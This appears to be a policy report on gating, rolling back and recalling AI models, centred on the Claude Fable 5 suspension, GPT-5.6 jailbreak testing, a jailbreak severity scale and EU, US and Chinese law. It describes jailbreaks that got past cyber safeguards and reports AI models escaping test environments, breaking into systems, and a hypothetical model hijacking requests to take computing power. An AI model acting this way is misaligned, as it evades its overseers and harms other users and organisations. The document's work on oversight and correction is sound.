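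A preview of this kind is better suited to showing whether safeguards obstruct legitimate work, because partners soon notice when one blocks ordinary debugging. But partners are unlikely to attack the model as a criminal would, and there are too few of them to reveal rare harms. If 2,000 people at the partner organisations had used GPT-5.6 without a serious incident, OpenAI could have ruled out only serious incident rates above about 1 in 670 users.

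Expert attackers provided better evidence about misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent several rounds trying to get past the safeguards. In every round up to launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

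These testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including access to the monitoring system's written reasoning and immediate feedback on what it flagged. OpenAI also argued that severe harm takes a long chain of steps, so an attacker who gets past one safeguard would still have to get past others. By launch, it had made the cyber safeguards stricter than on its earlier models, and they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. Those are reasonable grounds for releasing the model, but OpenAI had not published a condition that GPT-5.6 had to meet before access widened. The model would have failed a condition that required even one round of expert attack to end without a universal jailbreak.

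A rollout gate needs a named person who can keep it closed. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release after more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that no permission was necessary because decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI had said it was restricting the model at the government's request, so it was unclear who had to be satisfied before the restriction could end.

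### Harms that a gate misses

Some harms take longer to develop than a rollout lasts. In Uber's example, a feature reaches everyone on the fifth day, when only the first 1% of users have had it for four days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who spent weeks or months in delusional conversations with ChatGPT. They found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during such conversations. Nine of these people went to hospital, and three died. A five-day rollout could not have revealed harm that developed over months, though these cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis.

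More time alone would not have solved this, because OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. In March, Altman and other executives had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had. The company saw the emails as a sign of new behaviour to investigate, and released the more sycophantic HH the following month.

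OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more, so this does not prove that the chatbot harmed them. To separate the two explanations, a company could keep a small random group on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved to the new one. It would have to compare the heaviest users in each group as well as the group averages. If early results suggested that one version was harming people, it would have to stop the comparison.

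An attacker who finds a jailbreak during a small release also has a good reason to save it, because the company is watching closely and can fix the weakness before more valuable functions become available. A quiet first week is therefore about as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones, so it is almost no evidence that the safeguards work. The company should pay people to attack the model at each stage and repeat the attacks when it adds a function, since each new function may give attackers a reason to use their saved jailbreaks.

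Even without attackers, the first users may differ from later ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still fail in the rest. Testing with OpenAI's volunteers has the same weakness, because people who sign up to test a chatbot probably know more about its faults than most users do. A company worried about vulnerable teenagers will not learn much from these volunteers, or from software engineers at its corporate partners. It could start with a random sample within each important group, or exclude a group until it has separate evidence about that group.

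Finally, if a rollout widens automatically on a schedule, missing evidence can count as approval. Suppose the software that counts harmful answers breaks on the second day and reports none. No alarm sounds, and the model reaches everyone on schedule. That risk may be worth taking to release a minor app change quickly, but access to a model that could do serious harm should not be widened until the test has produced enough data to clear the next stage. The company can check the counter by feeding it a few known harmful answers each day, and pause the rollout if it misses them.

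## Restricting, rolling back or recalling a released model

If a company learns of a fault after a model has reached all its users, it has to restrict or withdraw a model that people already rely on. O'Brien and colleagues call these steps deployment corrections and sort them into five kinds.

| Correction | What the company can do | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list | The company knows who is causing the harm, or whom it can trust |
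| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of connected applications | The harm grows with volume, as with propaganda |
| Limit capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the model's working memory, stop customers from retraining it | The danger lies in one kind of output, such as a pathogen design |
| Limit uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software | A failure would be serious only in certain settings |
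| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers or delete it | The cause is unknown, or narrower limits have failed |

A company can combine these measures. It might let outside auditors retrain a model while forbidding everyone else to, or keep serving a few hospitals after cutting off the general public.

Retraining a model or rolling it back may not fix the problem. A developer can train a model to decline questions about pathogens, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model keeps the ability to answer them. A jailbreak may bring the answers back. A rollback fails if the older version has the same fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, so the developer may have to withdraw several versions until it knows which ones are safe.

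Some corrections also have to be automatic. A filter must block an answer containing a pathogen design, because the user would have the answer by the time an employee had read it. Staff still need a way to intervene manually, because nobody can write a trigger for every fault in advance.

### Four stages, and how far companies have got

O'Brien and colleagues based their procedure on how computer security teams handle break-ins. In the preparation stage, the company works out how its model could cause serious harm, sets triggers, writes a response plan and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. One sample trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers whose own safety depends on it, and move everyone else to the previous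 model.

Anthropic had prepared in some of these ways before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An older model, Opus 4.8, was already answering the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it described as costly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But it had not agreed with the government on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify taking the model down.

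In the second stage, monitoring, staff watch how people use the model, keep testing it and collect reports from outside. They then sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as approved security tests, and false alarms. Too many false alarms wear out the people who read them, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for a shutdown.

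*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June to detect misuse. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't count misuse that both systems missed. The method also exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

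In the execution stage, the company first contains the problem and then repairs its cause, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Disabling an account may be enough to contain the problem, unless the user has already shared the dangerous answer.

For the last stage, recovery, O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to check the repair, and they set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. The company should also find out why its earlier checks missed the fault. Government researchers tested Fable's new safeguards before it returned, but Anthropic itself gave the public explanation of what had gone wrong. NASA, by contrast, had investigators examine the Starliner flight.

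### What a fast withdrawal needs

A developer can switch a model off quickly, but replacing it for users is harder. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

To roll back a model, a company needs an older version that is ready to run and enough servers to run it. Suppose it answers 70% of its requests with a new model and 30% with the previous one, whose servers are 80% busy. If it withdraws the new model and every request needs about the same amount of computing, the older model's servers can handle only 37.5% of the total (0.30 ÷ 0.80). The company has to turn away more than 60% of requests for the hours it takes engineers to load the older model onto the freed servers. It can keep some servers in reserve to reduce the shortfall, or cap each person's use during those hours and serve the most important customers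 first.

Contracts can make it harder to withdraw a model. If a company has promised 99.9% availability, every hour of a withdrawal adds to the pressure to restore a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include an exception for emergencies and set refund terms in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them during a withdrawal. The contracts also have to bind any partner that holds a copy of the model. When Anthropic restored access to Fable, it started with its own services and said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

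Customers need different kinds of notice. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals can read about the withdrawal on a website. A company that built a mental health service on the model should hear directly and early, and should already have a substitute, such as a weaker model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues would make such backup plans a condition of contracts for safety-critical work.

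Finally, someone has to be allowed to give the order at any hour. In one scenario from the framework, a model starts returning answers unrelated to users' questions at 1 a.m., and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team has established that someone or something is hijacking requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. The model itself turns out to have been hijacking the requests and taking computing power from its other users.

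Factories have long given junior staff the authority to stop production. At Toyota, any worker could pull a cord to stop the line. By contrast, the safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic leave release decisions to the chief executive or a few senior people, which is reasonable for a launch but could delay an emergency response by hours.

### Claude Fable 5, from release to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'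 triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources on the other side who say the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though one unnamed source said the government had asked for its feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

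On the same day, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This is a second-hand account of a secret test, which TechSpot relays from *The Economist*, but it gave officials another reason to be nervous and helps explain why events then moved so quickly.

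On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't specify. When Anthropic didn't, the Commerce Department placed the models under export controls. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

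The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. This included people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, American law treats giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

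On Saturday 13 June, White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend.

On Friday 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed off, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, had met Lutnick while Amodei stayed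 in the background, which people familiar with the talks said had reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Users had been without it for about 18 days.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

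The 99% figure covers the classifier's performance against one technique, not against the variations an attacker would try next. The UK AI Security Institute still expected to find such variations in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's repairs. A more useful test would give the fixed model to people who know the old technique and measure how long they take to find another that works.

Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, that supports Anthropic's view that the model hadn't needed to be taken down.

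### Was the suspension justified?

The government was concerned about more than the flaws Amazon's researchers had found. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, and only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that officials regarded as dangerous. Sacks argued that any way past those safeguards was almost certainly serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because they were below Mythos's level. On this view, the same jailbreak matters more in a stronger model because it might lead to something worse.

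Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report cited by Nolan. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same, and its tests later confirmed this. In its statement of 12 June, it described the finding as a few minor flaws that were already known. In its post of 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first account made the finding sound milder than it was.

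The comparison with weaker models shows that this particular output was not very dangerous, but not what else the technique could have produced. Finding that out required using the technique to request things that only Mythos could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once advised on an international export-control agreement, read Amazon's report and reached a similar conclusion. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she calls the order "heavy handed" and describes the work in the report as what defenders do every day. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she judged Amazon's evidence directly instead of relying on Anthropic's summary.

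Some outsiders took the government's side. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, presents the case for the order as one of two readings of the events. On that reading, export controls have always covered software as well as goods, and an AI model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are for. This legal argument doesn't address whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Codenotary, a software security vendor, also defended the suspension in *Why the U.S. Government Was Right to Suspend Anthropic's Mythos 5*. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, took a position in between, saying that Mythos didn't need to be restricted yet but that later models might.

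Other critics objected mainly to the process. Senator Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Any company that expects a recall whenever it shares a worrying late result has a reason to share fewer of them.

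On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the jailbreak, but its handling of the warning is harder to defend. Its system could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent every request about software security there while it studied Amazon's report. This would have inconvenienced programmers for a few days. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. However, the company's source says officials did not explain the threat, which would have made it hard to contain. The government could also have asked for the narrower restriction before imposing a nationality rule that Anthropic could not apply.

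### What users lost

Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers can have come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that two earlier models were also withdrawn before many customers depended on them. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced offensive messages, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products.

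Even so, the suspension drew complaints beyond the security experts' open letter. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and now had less time to prepare before attackers caught up. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. European politicians took the episode as a warning about relying on models that a foreign government can switch off.

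These statements come from people who wanted the models back or had a political point to make, and they don't show how many flaws went unfixed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also noted that Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. A better measure would compare how many flaws the same security teams fixed in the weeks before, during and after the suspension.

Ordinary users can become attached to a model too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, but a company that withdraws a popular model because it harms some users should expect similar protests, possibly from the people most at risk.

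### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four things and add up the points:

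- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and prompting skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if there is no quick fix or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

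Suppose a tester finds a set of prompts that makes a model write attacks on the login pages of several office programs. Other public models usually fail at this, and an expert would need a week. The capability gain is high but below the maximum, because a third of the attacks don't work and the user has to know enough to discard them. Breadth is fairly low, because the prompts work on only one kind of flaw, but it would be zero only if they worked on a single instance of that flaw. Ease of weaponisation is high, since anyone who has the prompts succeeds on the first or second try. Discoverability is zero, because the tester needed two months to find the prompts and has told only the developer. The finding would probably score somewhere in the middle of the scale.

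A week later, someone posts the prompts online. Discoverability reaches its maximum, and the level may rise. The following year, a free tool can write the same attacks, so the capability gain drops to zero and the finding becomes CJS-0. The model has behaved the same way throughout. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that December would have been serious, but today every scanner detects it. A company should therefore rescore open findings whenever the technique spreads or the available tools improve.

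The drawback of measuring danger against existing tools is that a jailbreak scores zero, even if it produces a devastating attack, when the other leading models can be made to produce the same attack. Reviewers may raise a score at their discretion, but the draft doesn't list this among the reasons for doing so. The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable dispute, because Amazon's finding rates CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything in its report. That rating may be right, but Anthropic helped write the scale after the dispute had started, though it is some reassurance that Amazon helped too.

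Experience with software flaws suggests further problems with the draft jailbreak score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, compares the draft with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. For years, organisations used CVSS to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. The US government's cybersecurity agency no longer bases its repair deadlines on it. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers. The article, whose author belongs to a group working on a rival score, also favours having an independent standards body own the score.

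By August, the scale had made some progress, and Anthropic had opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5. Researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but still call on other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cyberattacks. They also object that companies grade the jailbreaks in their own models and have a reason to grade them leniently. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would score each report, alert every affected company and allow a limited time for repairs before publication.

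A score helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, including ones about chemical weapons, and got only an automatic reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

The scale also needs a required company response for each level. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to devastate a power grid. Its June post gives no response times for less severe jailbreaks.

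### Open weights

None of these corrections works reliably on a model with open weights, so the developer has to do its reconsidering before the upload.

Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open model on 11 July 2025, days before it was due, for more safety tests. He did not say how long the tests would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

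With the release, OpenAI published a paper by Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI's researchers had assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and retrain it to do harm, so they did this themselves, making the larger model as capable as they could in biology, with access to web browsing, and in hacking contests. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own servers and had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it did not advance much beyond them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

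This was the right kind of test, because a released model's refusals offer no protection against someone who can remove them. It is less clear what the delay added, since Altman hadn't specified which tests he wanted. The result also reflects the training methods and software tools of mid-2025. If someone later finds a much better way to retrain the model, OpenAI cannot recall the released copies.

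Cloud companies could then partly remedy the problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run on rented computers, whose owners could refuse to host a dangerous model. This would make it harder to offer the model to millions of people, but it would do little to stop a single attacker, because the larger gpt-oss model can run on one high-end graphics chip and the smaller one on a good laptop.

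## What the law requires when the evidence changes

No federal statute gives the US government a specific power to recall an AI model, so it used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. The European Union has had such a power since 2 August 2026. California and New York have passed laws that let them fine a developer for failing to report certain incidents, but neither state can order a model off the market.

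| | Binding? | Must the developer reassess? | Deadline | Who must be told | Can the authority stop or reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, under a general duty to assess and reduce risk | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents | AI Office | Yes, it can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of meeting the Act | Yes, when the case for release is "materially undermined" | A "reasonable" time to update the report; 2 to 15 days for incidents | AI Office | The power comes from the Act |
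| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only as far as the developer's own framework requires | 15 days for critical incidents; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an authority such as the police in emergencies | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours for incidents | The state | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | No | None | Nobody | No |
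| White House Accord | Voluntary | No published duty | None for new evidence | Nobody | No |

### When a European model report needs updating

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models whose harms could spread widely across the EU. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

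Before launch, each signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had asked for something similar.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

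- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or new tools.
- People are using the model differently, or developers have built it into different systems, to a material extent.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a much better way of testing models.

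These examples cover both faults the reviewers missed and later changes to the model or its circumstances. They also include incidents involving similar models, so a company may have to reopen its own assessment after a competitor's accident.

The threshold is still higher than the "may have caused" test for auditors. A single unconfirmed jailbreak might not give a company reasonable grounds to believe its whole justification has been undermined. But the code also requires continuous monitoring after release, and a company must investigate further if the monitoring reveals something worrying.

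Once the threshold is met, the company has to repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that still hold. It should finish the updated report "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. The weakness here, as with Anthropic's 30-day publication limit, is that the only fixed deadline starts after the company has finished its work.

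The rule is stricter for changes the company itself makes to a model. If such a change requires an update, the company must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities haven't changed, the company will release a more capable model within a month, or it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

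If the company finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, it has to bring them back to an acceptable level before it proceeds. The code lists holding back, restricting, withdrawing and recalling the model "as necessary". That goes further than the companies' own policies, in which METR did not identify a procedure for withdrawing a model in use. But the code doesn't expressly require a company to restrict a released model while the company is deciding whether the risk is acceptable, so a slow assessment could leave the model fully available for weeks.

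Samwald and colleagues do address who looks at the evidence. A company can meet one of the code's requirements partly by putting a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. That executive has less reason to defend a launch, but still works for the company that wants it. The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including, in most cases, a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

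### Reporting serious incidents

The code has firmer deadlines once a model has contributed to actual harm.

| What the model was involved in | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

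These periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and the company's response. A full analysis of the cause can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to submit a final report. The code doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report early.

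A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't trigger any of these deadlines. It may count as a near miss and so require an updated Model Report, but the only time limit for that update is a "reasonable" time.

### What the Commission can do about a released model

The European Commission can ask a developer for documents and information (European Commission, *Article 91*). Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model. It may then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*).

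Although the Act describes these measures as requests, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on recalls is looser and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law would still require a recall to be proportionate, but a developer can't tell from Article 93 how dangerous a model must be before the Commission may recall it.

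Under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding instead of taking further action. In the Fable 5 dispute, such talks could have led to a binding temporary restriction rather than a shutdown.

The first cases under these powers concern models that were still being tested: the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and a Claude model that, according to Anthropic, reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January.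 A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent these requests and was assessing the replies. It had not ordered a recall over these incidents.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk, Stanciuc reports. A narrow reading of the Act would leave the Commission with little power over a finding made before launch, when it is easiest to act on.

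### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

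The developer must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it launches a new or substantially modified model. SB 53 doesn't require it to revise that report when new evidence appears about an unchanged model. But if the developer promises a reassessment in its own framework, California can fine it for breaking that promise. This gives legal force to commitments that were once voluntary, and also gives companies a reason to promise less.

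Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers:

- injury or death caused by the theft of a model's weights, or by loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophe, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage
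- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been hurt. The list doesn't include failed classifiers or new jailbreaks. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but SB 53 doesn't give the state power to delay or recall a model.

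New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Late evidence of such a risk could have made a planned launch illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

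### Federal testing and the White House Accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the period before release. It told officials to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian regulator.

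The order doesn't require a developer to report anything it learns during those 30 days or afterwards. It also prohibits officials from using its section on model releases to create a mandatory licence or approval. Ten days later, the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5. The ban doesn't legally conflict with the order, which limits only what officials can do under that section and doesn't change export law. But a developer that relied on the order would have had no warning that its model could be offline within two weeks.

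Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, for which testing before release matters most. The EU's duties do apply to open models with systemic risk.

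On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, the White House published the dates that each company had agreed to, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

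- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also do not specify what an auditor should do if she learns of a problem after giving a favourable opinion. Without a rule like the one for financial auditors, she could have good evidence that an approval no longer holds but no duty to tell anyone outside the company.

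The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### China's rule on unlawful output

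Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and distributing it, correct the fault (for example, by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. The rule sets no fixed deadline, and it covers much more than safety because illegal content in China includes political speech that the government prohibits. Even so, it requires a provider to contain the problem promptly, which the European code doesn't clearly do while an assessment is under way.

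### One failure, found before and after launch

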